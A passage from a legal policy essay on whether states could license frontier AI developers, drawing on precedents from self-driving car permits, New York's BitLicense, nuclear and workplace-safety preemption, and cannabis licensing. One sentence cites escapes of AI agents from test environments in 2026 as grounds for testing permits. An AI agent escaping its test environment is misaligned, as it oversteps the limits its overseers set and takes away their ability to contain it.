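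The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced in February 2026, could end California's permit requirement for companies that comply with federal rules. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that under the bill, states could not even partly prevent companies from making automated driving systems or bringing them to market. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, this restriction would protect manufacturers that have the required federal safety case, and states would keep their authority over traffic, registration and insurance.

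California could argue that its permits are traffic rules. The companies would answer that a permit requirement prohibits a car until the state grants the permit, and their argument would probably be stronger. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted no.

A bill on driverless trucks won much more support from Democrats. The House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard requiring driverless trucks to be at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. It would also confirm that federal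 preemption of state truck safety laws covers driverless trucks. Manufacturers would certify their own compliance with a safety case. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* points out that nothing would change on the road until the federal rule was in place.

Congress would therefore adopt the document at the center of California's system but take away some or all of the state's power to reject it. Neither bill has become law. The House had not voted on the highway bill by early December 2026. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), Congress will probably extend the existing highway law and leave the matter to the next Congress, which may start over.

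### New York's BitLicense

Federal law already addressed virtual currency when New York acted. In 2013 the Treasury Department had said that businesses exchanging it must register as money transmitters and follow anti-money-laundering rules. Federal law has also supported state licensing since 1992 by making it a federal crime to run a money transmitting business without a state license where the state makes that a crime. But no federal agency decided whether a virtual currency exchange was sound enough to hold customers' money.

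New York's Department of Financial Services, which now also houses the office that takes AI developers' disclosure statements, filled that gap in June 2015 with a license commonly called the BitLicense. It covers firms that store, transmit, exchange, issue or control virtual currency for customers, or buy and sell it as a customer business. A firm needs the license, wherever it is located, if its business involves New York or a New York resident. Shops that accept bitcoin and people who buy it for themselves do not need one. Firms with a New York banking or trust charter can get the department's approval to do the same business without a separate license.

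The rules also exempt the development and distribution of software "in and of itself", so a programmer in New York could write a new virtual currency without a license. A company needed a license before it could hold the coins for customers.

The department investigates an applicant's finances, experience, "character and general fitness", and asks whether the business will command the community's confidence. Vanel's AI bill uses nearly the same test. The test suits virtual currency better than AI because most of the risks at an exchange are theft, fraud or insolvency, and honest managers with enough capital can prevent much of that. The applicant pays $5,000, submits fingerprints and a business plan, and must satisfy the department about its cybersecurity and controls on money laundering. Once licensed, it files quarterly accounts, keeps records for seven years and needs written approval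 before it offers a materially new product.

The department was slow to grant licenses. It is supposed to decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application, but it can extend that period and it determines when an application is complete. It granted the first license, to Circle, in September 2015 and the third, to Coinbase, in January 2017. By June 2020 it had approved about 25 firms, including those with trust charters.

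The exchange Bittrex applied for a license in 2015 and was able to serve New Yorkers while it waited. In April 2019 the department refused its application and told it to leave the state, partly because its checks on customers were so poor that it had accounts in the names of Elvis Presley and Donald Duck. The refusal looks justified, but the department seems to have taken too long to reach it, since New Yorkers were trading on the exchange for those almost four years.

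Other firms left New York without applying. Kraken, a large exchange, pulled out in August 2015 because it thought complying would cost more than it could earn from New Yorkers. Bitfinex also left, as did ShapeShift, which did not want to collect its customers' personal details. All three kept operating elsewhere.

Critics can cite their departure as evidence that New York deprived its residents of useful services and drove away young companies. The department can reply that a license that never keeps anyone out accomplishes little. The departures may also have been incomplete. In 2018 the state attorney general's office referred Kraken and two other exchanges to the department because they might still have been serving New Yorkers without a license.

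### What Congress did with state licenses for stablecoins

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on July 18, 2025, ten years after New York adopted the BitLicense. The act covers only payment stablecoins, which are virtual coins that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins. Issuing these coins in the United States without permission under the act will become illegal by January 18, 2027 at the latest.

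Either a federal regulator or a state can grant that permission. A company with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins in circulation may choose state supervision if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones. The state certifies that they are, and a committee of three federal officials reviews the certification.

A state-supervised issuer that passes $10 billion in outstanding coins has 360 days to move to the federal rules, which a federal regulator and the state then enforce together. Otherwise, it must stop issuing new coins until it is back under the limit, unless it gets a federal waiver. The act makes waivers easier to get for issuers from states that were already supervising this business, which considerably benefits New York.

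The act overrides any requirement that a federally approved stablecoin issuer get a state license, so states can no longer keep such a company out by denying it one. States keep their consumer protection laws, and the BitLicense still applies to firms that deal in bitcoin and other coins that aren't stablecoins.

Some of New York's best-known licensees soon sought federal charters. In December 2025 the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency conditionally approved national trust bank charters for Circle, Ripple and Paxos, all of which New York had licensed or chartered. New York's decade of licensing was still useful, since it protected customers in the meantime and helped show Congress a workable rule. But a state that licenses first should expect its largest licensees to prefer a single federal regulator once they can have one.

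The GENIUS Act's $10 billion line, which leaves the smaller companies to the states, would suit AI poorly. The strictest duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A similar split would put nearly all of those developers under federal regulation and leave the states to regulate the smaller companies they had exempted from those duties.

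### Cars, coins and models

California's deployment permit is good support for an AI deployment license because the state lets a company build whatever it likes but decides whether the product reaches the public. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) place self-driving cars among the uses of AI where states have traditional advantages in making policy. They think the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, which has huge fixed costs and a national market.

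The comparison is weaker on location. A car drives on streets the state controls, and the people it might hit are nearby. A model can answer someone in Albany from a data center in Oregon, and if it helps that person attack a computer network, the victims may be in neither state.

The BitLicense is closer to the imagined deployment license because it depends on where the customer is. Exchanges already have to identify their customers under anti-money-laundering rules, so they can usually tell who lives in New York. An AI developer may know only a customer's email address and payment card. It could block most New Yorkers by IP address, but some would get around the block. If a state demanded certainty, the developer would have to collect identity documents from everyone.

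Neither precedent helps much with published model weights, because a developer cannot exclude New Yorkers from a file that anyone can copy. Bitcoin's software raised the same problem, and New York responded by licensing the businesses that stood between the software and the customer. A state could likewise license companies that host open models for paying users, though people could still run the models on their own computers.

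Support for a development license is weaker. California requires a permit to test unfinished self-driving cars, but only on public roads. A company can write its software, run simulations and drive on a private track without one. A fair equivalent for AI would be a permit for tests in which a model might reach other people's computers. The escapes of AI agents from test environments in 2026 are a good argument for such a permit, but not for one that covers every large training run.

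A state also could not easily copy California's in-state testing requirement for AI models. California has a good reason to want self-driving trucks tested on its own roads, which differ from those in other states. But a model behaves the same in a Nevada laboratory as in a California one, so the requirement would be open to the same objection as Arizona's cantaloupe order.

The BitLicense does not support the case for a development license, because it exempts software development. New York's power over companies based there is a better precedent. In February 2023 the Department of Financial Services ordered Paxos, a New York trust company, to stop issuing a stablecoin under the brand of the exchange Binance. About $16 billion of the coins were in circulation, many held by people with no connection to New York. The order stopped the issue of new coins for everyone. A state with a development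 license could similarly stop a training run even if people in all fifty states were waiting for the resulting model.

But Paxos had chosen to be a New York company and presumably valued the reputation that came with the state's supervision. A frontier developer that saw no such benefit could train its next model in another state.

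## Nuclear plants and hazardous-waste workers, where federal law covers safety

A company needs a federal license to run a nuclear power plant, and workers who clean up hazardous waste need training that meets federal standards. California and Illinois each added requirements, which businesses challenged in the U.S. Supreme Court. California won in 1983 because it said its concern was costs. Illinois lost in 1992 even though it said it was protecting the public as well as workers.

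### California's halt on new reactors

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under federal licenses, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. States continued to decide whether their residents needed a new power plant and what its electricity should cost.

Used reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. By the early 1980s American utilities had accumulated about 8,000 metric tons of it, generally in pools beside the reactors, and had nowhere permanent to put it. Scientists had considered burying it in salt, sinking it into the seabed and launching it into space.

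California already required utilities to get a certificate, in effect a license, from a state commission before building any power plant. In 1976 the legislature barred the commission from certifying more nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste. The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium. Justice Byron White wrote that Congress had given the federal government control of radiation safety and left the states in charge of need, cost and land use. California had argued that it could also halt construction until it was satisfied that reactors were safe. White rejected this, writing that a moratorium based on safety would fall "squarely within the prohibited field". California's moratorium survived because he accepted the state's economic explanation that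 reactors might have to shut down if their storage pools filled up, which would make nuclear power expensive and unreliable.

The utilities had some reason to doubt that explanation. Legislators had passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that proposed a similar ban and openly cited the danger to Californians, but which voters rejected. The moratorium also didn't tell the commission to consider what disposal would cost. White declined to look for a hidden motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. He also thought the search would be pointless, since California could still stop new reactors by refusing certificates one at a time on economic grounds. He added that Congress could deal with it if states misused that power.

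The NRC had decided that it could safely keep licensing reactors before anyone solved the waste problem. That decision did not help the utilities, because an NRC license allows a company to build a reactor but doesn't require it to. Thomas Gibbons's federal license was enough to get his steamboats into New York because Congress meant it to authorize the voyage, but Congress did not intend an NRC license to settle whether a state needed the plant.

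Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have gone further and let a state refuse reactors because it feared a meltdown. He thought the state had the authority to decide whether to build a plant, and the NRC to decide how to build and run it. The NRC judged whether reactors were safe enough but did not weigh their dangers against those of other ways to generate power. If the states couldn't do so either, the choice would be left to the utilities alone.

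White wrote that a state could not regulate how a company constructs or operates a reactor, even for reasons unrelated to safety. Oddly, a state could therefore reject every new reactor on economic grounds but could not approve one on condition that the utility change the design.

The Court let the utilities sue before they had applied for a certificate, because planning a plant took 12 to 14 years and cost millions of dollars. But it declined to rule on a companion law that required the commission to check each plant's storage space, since the commission might never find a plant's space inadequate. An AI developer could similarly expect an early ruling on whether a state may require a license at all, but it might have to wait until the agency refused it a license before challenging a condition applied case by case.

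### Virginia's ban on uranium mining

The largest known uranium deposit in the United States, about 119 million pounds of ore, lies under Coles Hill, Virginia. Prospectors found it in the late 1970s. In 1982 the state banned uranium mining for a year, and in 1983 it extended the ban until the legislature set up a permit program, which it has never done. A company called Virginia Uranium failed to persuade legislators to lift the ban, then sued.

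After uranium ore is mined, a mill grinds it and extracts the uranium with chemicals, leaving behind radioactive sand known as tailings. The NRC regulates the mill and the tailings, but it has no authority over mining on private land because its power begins only after someone removes the uranium from the ground. The company argued that Virginia's real aim in banning mining was to prevent milling and tailings storage, whose safety only the NRC may regulate.

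In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company 6–3, but no opinion had the support of more than three justices. The opinions, as reproduced by FindLaw, differ on motive.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Kavanaugh, wrote that preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". He warned that if judges examined motives, legislators would have a reason to stop debating honestly, and companies would want to question legislators under oath. Courts might also uphold a law in one state and strike down an identical law in another because the sponsors had given different speeches. Gorsuch thought the Court might have given too much weight to California's purpose in its 1983 decision, but he did not propose overruling it.

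Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought Gorsuch had said more than he needed to. In her view, Congress had left private uranium mining to the states, so Virginia could ban it for any reason. She accepted that courts may sometimes need to examine a state's purpose, and thought doing so had been proper in the California case because the NRC closely regulates reactor construction.

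Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito. He would have struck down any state law with both the purpose and the effect of regulating nuclear safety, whatever activity it appeared to cover. At that stage of the case, Virginia had offered no other purpose for its ban. He warned that his colleagues' approach would let a state evade federal law as long as it was not "boneheaded enough to express its real purpose" in the statute.

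Some states had already tried to regulate nuclear facilities indirectly. Utah, which didn't want a storage site for used nuclear fuel, restricted the services counties could provide to one, such as police and fire protection, and removed the limited liability of the site's owners. A federal appeals court struck down those laws in 2004. Another appeals court ruled in 2013 that a Vermont statute was a pretext for regulating radiation safety.

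I think Roberts is more persuasive about evasion, but Gorsuch is right that Roberts's test would be hard to apply. Hammond (2019), in *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, describes the justices' approaches to legislative purpose as "in a state of flux". Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court, so a state cannot safely predict how today's justices would treat its motives.

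### Illinois' licenses for hazardous-waste workers

In 1986 Congress ordered federal safety standards for people who work with hazardous waste. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued training rules in response. In 1988 Illinois passed two laws that required some of the same workers to get state licenses.

The state required crane operators to have 4,000 hours of experience, according to ELR's *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Ass'n*, a summary for environmental lawyers. That is about 500 working days, while the federal rules required three days of supervised field experience. A trade association of waste companies sued the director of the state's environmental agency, a post Mary Gade held by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

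Illinois argued that it was regulating more than workplaces, because an unqualified crane operator at a toxic dump could poison the neighbors as well as his coworkers. The U.S. Supreme Court's transcript shows that John Simon, the state's lawyer, began his argument with the danger to "the general public and the environment".

Illinois lost *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992) in the U.S. Supreme Court by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor concluded that Congress wanted employers to follow one set of workplace safety rules, either federal or state. An OSHA standard displaces any state law that "directly, substantially, and specifically" regulates the same issue, according to LexPlug's case summary. This applies even if the state law also protects the public. Traffic and fire safety laws are generally not displaced, because they apply to workers and everyone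 else alike.

Justice David Souter, writing for the dissenters, thought that OSHA's standards could be a minimum. A company could obey both governments by giving its workers the extra training.

Casebriefs describes two ways the workplace act lets states keep their own rules. A state may regulate any safety issue on which OSHA has no standard in effect. It may also submit a plan to regulate an issue that OSHA does cover, and enforce its own standards once the federal government approves the plan. More than 20 states now run such programs for private employers. Illinois did not have an approved plan, so its licensing laws were not protected from federal preemption.

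### When a second purpose saves a license

A court applying these cases to an AI license would start with the federal statute. If Congress had given a federal body authority over only some activities, a state could probably license the others, as Virginia could ban mining. If the state's license covered an activity within the federal body's authority, the court would have to decide whether that authority displaced state law at once or only after the federal body issued a standard. The NRC's authority over reactor safety excludes the states even where the NRC has no rule on a particular point, while OSHA's authority displaces state law only on issues where OSHA has issued a standard.

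The state's purpose would matter only then. California and Illinois both had a purpose that Congress had left to the states, but California's rule didn't tell anyone how to make a reactor safe. Illinois protected the public by setting how much training workers needed, which OSHA had also set. Illinois couldn't enforce the public safety part of its license without also enforcing the workplace part.

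Most AI licenses would resemble Illinois'. Suppose Congress put a federal agency in charge of frontier model safety, and a state kept a license that required developers to test whether their models could attack computer networks. Even if the state said that the tests also protected local jobs and consumers, the license would probably be preempted, because the tests would still address the same danger that the federal agency regulates.

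A development license based on a data center's demand for electricity would be closer to California's certificate. States have long decided whether their power grids need new capacity, and a shortage could raise everyone's bills. But this license would let officials examine the data center but not the model, so it would be of little use to a state worried about a catastrophe.

California, New York and Illinois have all said openly that their frontier AI laws address catastrophic risks. If one of them later defended a safety license as an economic measure, a judge who agreed with Roberts would be unlikely to believe it.

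### Whether voluntary federal testing can preempt

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, is the nearest thing to a federal safety regulator for frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in 2025 that CAISI's work included evaluating models for national security risks and producing security guidelines. It tests models by agreement with their developers.

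The NRC has far more power than CAISI. It licenses reactors, writes binding rules and keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. CAISI cannot make a developer submit a model under these agreements, and a developer that declines can release the model without CAISI's permission. The bills that would give CAISI more authority have not passed.

Voluntary testing on these terms almost certainly does not preempt a state license. The Supremacy Clause gives force to federal law, and an agreement to test a model is not a law that binds the states. A good test result is not a federal license either, and even an NRC license, which Congress created by statute, did not oblige California to accept a reactor.

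A developer might respond that the federal government chose voluntary testing as a policy, and that a state license would defeat it. A similar argument succeeded in Geier v. American Honda (2000). The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints while it phased them in. The Court held 5–4 that an injured driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag. But the department had put that choice in a binding regulation, under a statute that required it to write safety standards, and CAISI's testing agreements are not that kind of regulation.

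A particular license condition could still conflict with federal law. For example, if a CAISI test produced classified information, a state could not make the developer hand it over. The developer would be excused from that condition but would still need the license.

### What kind of statute would displace a safety license

Bullock suggests that Congress preempt state law only on the subjects its own rules cover. A federal law on whistleblowers and transparency, for instance, would displace only state laws on those subjects. Congress can write whatever preemption clause it likes, but if it left the question to the courts, the result would probably depend on how much power it gave the federal agency.

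| What Congress might create | Closest comparison | Likely effect on a state license based on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent, funded program of voluntary tests | Federal safety assessments for self-driving cars | The license stands |
| Mandatory incident reports and disclosures | California's SB 53 | The license probably stands, though its reporting conditions may not |
| Power to set binding safety standards for models | OSHA | The license stands until the agency sets a standard on the same issue |
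| Exclusive power to license models for safety | The NRC | The license falls, even if the agency has not yet written detailed rules |

Under the third kind of statute, a state could spend years hiring experts and reviewing models, then have its licensing requirement preempted when the federal agency issued a standard, even a weak one. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states run approved programs, as it did for workplace safety, or by making the federal standard a minimum that states could exceed.

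Even if an exclusive federal license ended states' power to license AI developers, injured people might still be able to sue developers under state law. In Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee (1984), the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company for contaminating a worker with plutonium, although the state could not have regulated the plant's radiation safety.

Congress might also regulate only part of the process, giving a federal agency authority over the release of models but not their training. A state development license would then resemble Virginia's mining ban. Gorsuch's and Ginsburg's opinions would support the state, while Roberts would ask whether the state was really trying to control releases.

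If Congress instead regulated only training, a state might try to use a deployment license to keep out models that met the federal rules but not its own. California tried something similar when it banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, even though federal law governed how slaughterhouses handled those pigs. In National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), the Court unanimously struck down the sales ban, because otherwise a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in violation of it.

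The federal meat law had an express preemption clause, which Ginsburg considered important when she distinguished the case in 2019. A deployment license would have a better chance if no such clause applied to it. An express clause could take away a state's best way of influencing how developers train models outside its borders.

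## Cannabis, licensed by states and prohibited by federal law

States began licensing cannabis businesses without federal permission, whereas nuclear plants operate with it and the legal disputes are over what a state may add. Congress banned cannabis in 1970, except for approved research, and states have since licensed thousands of businesses to grow and sell it. Mondaq's *9th Circuit Says Dormant Commerce Clause Does Not Apply To Cannabis* (2026) counts 40 states that permit some medical use and 24, plus the District of Columbia, that let adults use it recreationally, and puts the industry's size at $38 billion.

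Cannabis licensing supports the case for state AI licenses less than it may seem to. Supporters could argue that if states can license a federal crime on such a scale, they can license something federal law doesn't mention. The main weakness in that comparison is that a cannabis license and an AI license do opposite things.

### How a state can license a federal crime

Diane Monson grew six marijuana plants at her home in California to treat her back pain. In 2002, county deputies and agents of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) came to her house. The deputies decided the plants were legal under California's medical marijuana law, but after a three-hour standoff, the federal agents destroyed them. Monson sued along with Angel Raich, a seriously ill woman whose caregivers grew marijuana for her for free.

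In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against two California patients who used home-grown medical marijuana. They argued that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not reach their marijuana because it had never crossed a state line or been for sale. Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that Congress could reasonably fear that home-grown marijuana would leak into the national market and make the federal ban harder to enforce. Congress could therefore prohibit all of it, regardless of California law.

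Under Raich, Congress can regulate even six cannabis plants in a garden, so a developer or a state certainly could not block federal regulation of a frontier model by arguing that its training run takes place entirely inside one data center.

But the decision left California's law in force. Monson's neighbors could keep growing marijuana under state law, though the DEA could still enforce the federal ban against them. Two other rules explain why federal law has never ended the state programs.

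The Controlled Substances Act contains a clause on state law, which the U.S. Code's *Application of State law* (2011) reproduces. The clause disclaims any intent to occupy the field. Under it, the Act displaces a state law only if there is a "positive conflict", so that the federal and state provisions "cannot consistently stand together". Congress wrote the clause when every state banned marijuana, and probably wanted to ensure that states could keep prosecuting drug dealers, but the clause has since protected states that stopped prosecuting them.

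The other rule is the Constitution's anti-commandeering doctrine. Congress can prohibit people from selling marijuana, but it cannot order a state to prohibit it. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 1992 to strike down a federal law that pushed states into taking ownership of radioactive waste, and in 1997 to excuse local sheriffs from running background checks on gun buyers. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), a sports betting case, the Court confirmed that Congress also cannot stop a state from repealing its own prohibitions.

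A state may repeal its marijuana laws and leave the federal government to enforce its ban alone. This matters in practice because state and local police have long made nearly all marijuana arrests.

### Declining to punish, and giving permission

Licensing seems to go further than repeal and to be the part of a state program most likely to conflict with federal law. A state that repeals a crime only stops punishing people for it, but to license a dispensary, an official examines an application and gives a particular business permission to do what Congress has made a felony. *Does Federal Law Preempt State Marijuana Law?* adds that states also profit from the trade by taxing licenses and sales.

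The Oregon Supreme Court drew roughly that line in Emerald Steel Fabricators v. Bureau of Labor and Industries (2010). The company let a temporary drill-press operator go a week after he told it that he used medical marijuana under a state card. Oregon's labor bureau ruled that the company had discriminated against him because of a disability. State law did not protect employees who were using drugs illegally, so the case depended on whether his use was legal.

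The court held that it wasn't. Oregon could exempt him from its own criminal penalties, but federal law preempted the part of the state's law that authorized him to use marijuana, because that part was an obstacle to Congress's purpose. Two justices dissented.

Other courts have read federal preemption more narrowly. When San Diego County objected to issuing identification cards to medical marijuana patients, a California appeals court ruled in 2008 that the "positive conflict" clause preempts a state law only if it is impossible to obey both that law and federal law, not if the state law merely obstructs a federal purpose. A patient can obey both laws by not using marijuana, and no federal law forbids a county to print a card. The Oregon court considered this reading and rejected it.

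The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Ter Beek v. City of Wyoming (2014) that a city could not cite federal law to punish a patient whom state law protected. The state law shielded him only from state and local penalties, so the federal government could still punish him. An Arizona appeals court came closest to addressing licensing in 2016, after a county refused to process zoning papers for a dispensary. The court held that federal law did not prevent the state from issuing the documents that dispensaries needed to operate.

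The Arizona court's view seems better, at least for licenses. If a federal court struck down Colorado's licensing rules as an unlawful authorization but left in place the state's decision not to punish sellers, Colorado would have marijuana shops without inspections, purchase limits or background checks on owners. That seems unlikely to help Congress suppress the drug. A marijuana license permits some sales, but it also gives the state a reason to punish everyone who sells without one, and the federal government does not object to that punishment.

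The U.S. Supreme Court has never settled the matter. Nebraska and Oklahoma asked it to strike down Colorado's system in 2014, complaining that large amounts of Colorado marijuana were entering their states. The Court declined to hear the case in 2016, over the dissent of Justices Thomas and Alito.

### A memorandum, and a line in the budget

The federal government could still have prosecuted the licensees. In August 2013, Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memorandum listing eight enforcement priorities, such as keeping marijuana away from children, keeping the profits away from gangs and stopping shipments to states where it was illegal. Where a state had strong rules and enforced them, prosecutors would generally leave other marijuana cases to the state.

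States built their programs around the memorandum's eight priorities, and investors funded licensed businesses. But the memorandum only stated how officials meant to use their enforcement discretion, and Cole wrote that it gave nobody a legal defense. It also could not have displaced state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives no priority to the preferences of federal officers, as the Supreme Court said in Kansas v. Garcia (2020).

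On January 4, 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the memorandum in a one-page document. Shops in California had begun selling to recreational customers three days earlier. Sessions did not need a vote in Congress, a public comment period, or proof that the old policy had failed.

The crackdown licensees feared never came. Senator Cory Gardner of Colorado, a Republican, held up Justice Department nominations until President Trump assured him in April 2018 that the federal government would not go after his state's industry. The industry's size protected it better than Cole's memorandum did, because licensed cannabis by then had customers, employees and taxpayers in many states, and a prosecutor who closed the shops would have annoyed many voters.

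Medical marijuana had firmer protection. In December 2014 Congress added a rider (a condition attached to a spending bill) that bars the Justice Department from using its money to stop states from implementing their medical marijuana laws. Congress has repeatedly imposed such limits, according to Mondaq's *Dormant Commerce Clause Meets Cannabis* (2026). The rider has never covered recreational marijuana.

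The Justice Department at first argued that the rider stopped it only from suing states. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in United States v. McIntosh (2016), which combined ten appeals from California and Washington. The court reasoned that prosecuting people whom a state permits to sell marijuana prevents the state from giving practical effect to its law. Defendants could therefore have a hearing on whether they had strictly complied with state medical marijuana law, and the department could not spend money prosecuting those who had.

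The First Circuit later declined to require strict compliance with state law in United States v. Bilodeau (2022), reasoning that nearly everyone in a heavily regulated business eventually breaks some rule. It still let the prosecution proceed because the defendants had used their Maine paperwork as cover for sales to people who weren't patients.

The spending rider gave state licensees the closest thing they had to a federal defense. The sale remains a federal crime, but the government lacks the money to prosecute it. The Ninth Circuit warned that Congress could restore the money at any time, and that prosecutors could then charge people for sales they had made while the rider was in force. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges.

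### What the license could not provide

Prosecutors were only part of the problem. A business needs many things from federal law that an official cannot supply by leaving it alone.

Banks were wary of the industry because handling the proceeds of a federal drug crime can be money laundering. In 2014, the Treasury Department published guidance on how banks could serve licensees if the banks filed regular reports on them, and several hundred banks and credit unions have served licensees this way. Many others decided the customers weren't worth the risk, and plenty of shops still handle large amounts of cash.

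A licensee that failed could not rely on a bankruptcy court to resolve its debts. Frank Arenas, who grew marijuana in Denver with a Colorado license, filed for bankruptcy with his wife. In 2015, a federal appellate panel upheld the dismissal of their case because the trustee would have committed a federal crime by taking control of the plants and selling them to pay creditors.

The tax rule cost licensees more. Since 1982, section 280E of the tax code has denied deductions to anyone trafficking in drugs on Schedule I or Schedule II, the two most restricted federal categories. The seller may subtract what it paid for its stock, but not its rent or wages. A marijuana shop with $10 million in sales that spent $6 million on stock and $3 million on everything else would make $1 million but owe tax on $4 million. At the 21 percent corporate rate, it would owe $840,000, while a shoe shop with the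 same accounts would owe $210,000.

Contracts are unreliable too, since courts generally won't enforce an agreement to commit a crime. Colorado passed a law to make marijuana contracts enforceable, but federal judges aren't bound by a state's view of what federal law permits. The Sixth Circuit recently reversed a $31.8 million jury verdict against a subsidiary of Curaleaf, one of the largest cannabis companies. Law360's *6th Circ. Spotlights Cannabis Contract Enforceability Risks* concludes from the case that a state license may not be enough to make a contract enforceable in federal court.

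A state license can even help federal prosecutors, because an applicant tells the state who owns the business, where it is and what it intends to sell, and federal agents can subpoena the file. In 2011 a federal magistrate judge ordered Michigan to hand over medical marijuana records to the DEA.

### Partial legalization in 2026

On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced an order moving marijuana products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and marijuana covered by a state medical license, from Schedule I to the less restricted Schedule III. Recreational marijuana stayed in Schedule I, even where a state licenses it, according to National Law Review's *Marijuana* (2026).

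Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche skipped the usual rulemaking procedure by relying on his power to carry out a drug treaty. The treaty requires a government agency to buy the whole cannabis crop, so the DEA will buy each registered grower's harvest at a nominal price and immediately sell it back, as Mondaq's *DOJ's April 2026 Cannabis Order* (2026) describes.

A medical marijuana business now needs a DEA registration as well as its state license. *DEA Final Order Creates Federal Pathway For Medical Marijuana* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the DEA must treat the state license as "conclusive evidence" of state authorization when deciding whether to grant the registration. If the state suspends or revokes the license, the federal registration is suspended automatically. A marijuana grower therefore can't rely on a federal registration without the state's approval, whereas Thomas Gibbons's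 federal license let him run steamboats despite New York's monopoly.

This is a considerable victory for the states. The attorney general found that they had shown they could regulate medical marijuana well, and the punishing tax rule doesn't apply to Schedule III products. A state that licensed AI developers early could similarly hope that Congress or a federal agency would eventually accept its tests instead of inventing new ones.

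But the change has been hard on some licensees. *Medical Marijuana Companies Sue DEA In Federal Court Over Restrictions It Imposed* (Angell, 2026) reports that the DEA registered hundreds of medical businesses in October. *Federal Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Cannabis Supply Chain Deadline* (Rodríguez) reports that the agency had received about 7,100 applications. On October 30 the DEA published guidance on which businesses could trade with each other. Businesses that had applied by June 26 could keep operating while their applications were pending, but from November 29 they could trade only with one another and with registered companies.

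That would have split each state's market in two. Three companies sued on November 18, according to National Law Review's *Back to the Deadline* (2026). One, in Oklahoma, predicted it would become insolvent, and another, in Arizona, expected to lose 70 percent of its staff. On November 25, the D.C. Circuit temporarily suspended the trading restriction for businesses that had applied in time, though National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit* (2026) stresses that the court has not yet decided whether the restriction is lawful.

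Some licensees may be denied federal registration because of the state they are in. *DEA Medical Marijuana Registration* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, says that the DEA has begun denying applications from businesses in states that also allow recreational sales, reportedly citing the states' rules rather than anything the applicants did. A business that is denied remains lawful under state law and unlawful under federal law, but it has now described its operations to the DEA.

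More changes may follow. *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the DEA held a hearing on moving all marijuana to Schedule III and filed its last brief in November. Opponents are trying to undo the April order in court, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in the meantime, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling*.

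### Licenses reserved for residents

Federal prohibition may also let states favor their own residents when licensing cannabis businesses, which the dormant Commerce Clause normally forbids. Many states and cities wanted their residents to get the licenses, often to help people hurt by the old drug laws. Appeals courts disagree about whether the clause forbids this when the whole trade is a federal crime.

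Maine required the officers and directors of medical dispensaries to live in the state. The First Circuit struck down the rule in 2022, reasoning that an interstate cannabis market exists despite the federal prohibition. New York gave priority to applicants with marijuana convictions under New York law. Californians with California convictions sued and won in the Second Circuit in *Variscite NY Four, LLC v. New York State Cannabis Control Board* (2025). The court worried that states would use the period of prohibition to entrench local businesses, which would have a head start if Congress legalized the trade.

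Kenneth Gay, who lives in Michigan, did worse in the Ninth Circuit, where a panel upheld two residency rules for cannabis licenses. Washington State required dispensary owners to have lived there for six months, and rejected his company's application for that reason. Sacramento reserved certain licenses for current or former residents of the city. Writing for the panel in *Peridot Tree WA, Inc. v. WA State LCB*, Judge Bress (2026) reasoned that the dormant Commerce Clause protects a national market, and that judges had no reason to protect a market Congress had outlawed.

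One problem with the Ninth Circuit's argument is that a residency rule does nothing to enforce the federal ban, since Washington doesn't reduce marijuana sales by reserving them for Washingtonians. The April order has also made the argument harder to apply to medical marijuana, because Congress's statute now allows some of that trade. Robert Mikos, a law professor who studies cannabis, said in Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Law Week Jan. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) that reclassifying the drug could "take away a lot of the force" of the decision. The city of Los Angeles, which is defending its own program, told the Ninth Circuit in October that the recent federal changes make no difference, according to Reisman's *LA Tells 9th Circ. DOJ Pot Shift Can't Revive License Appeal* (2026).

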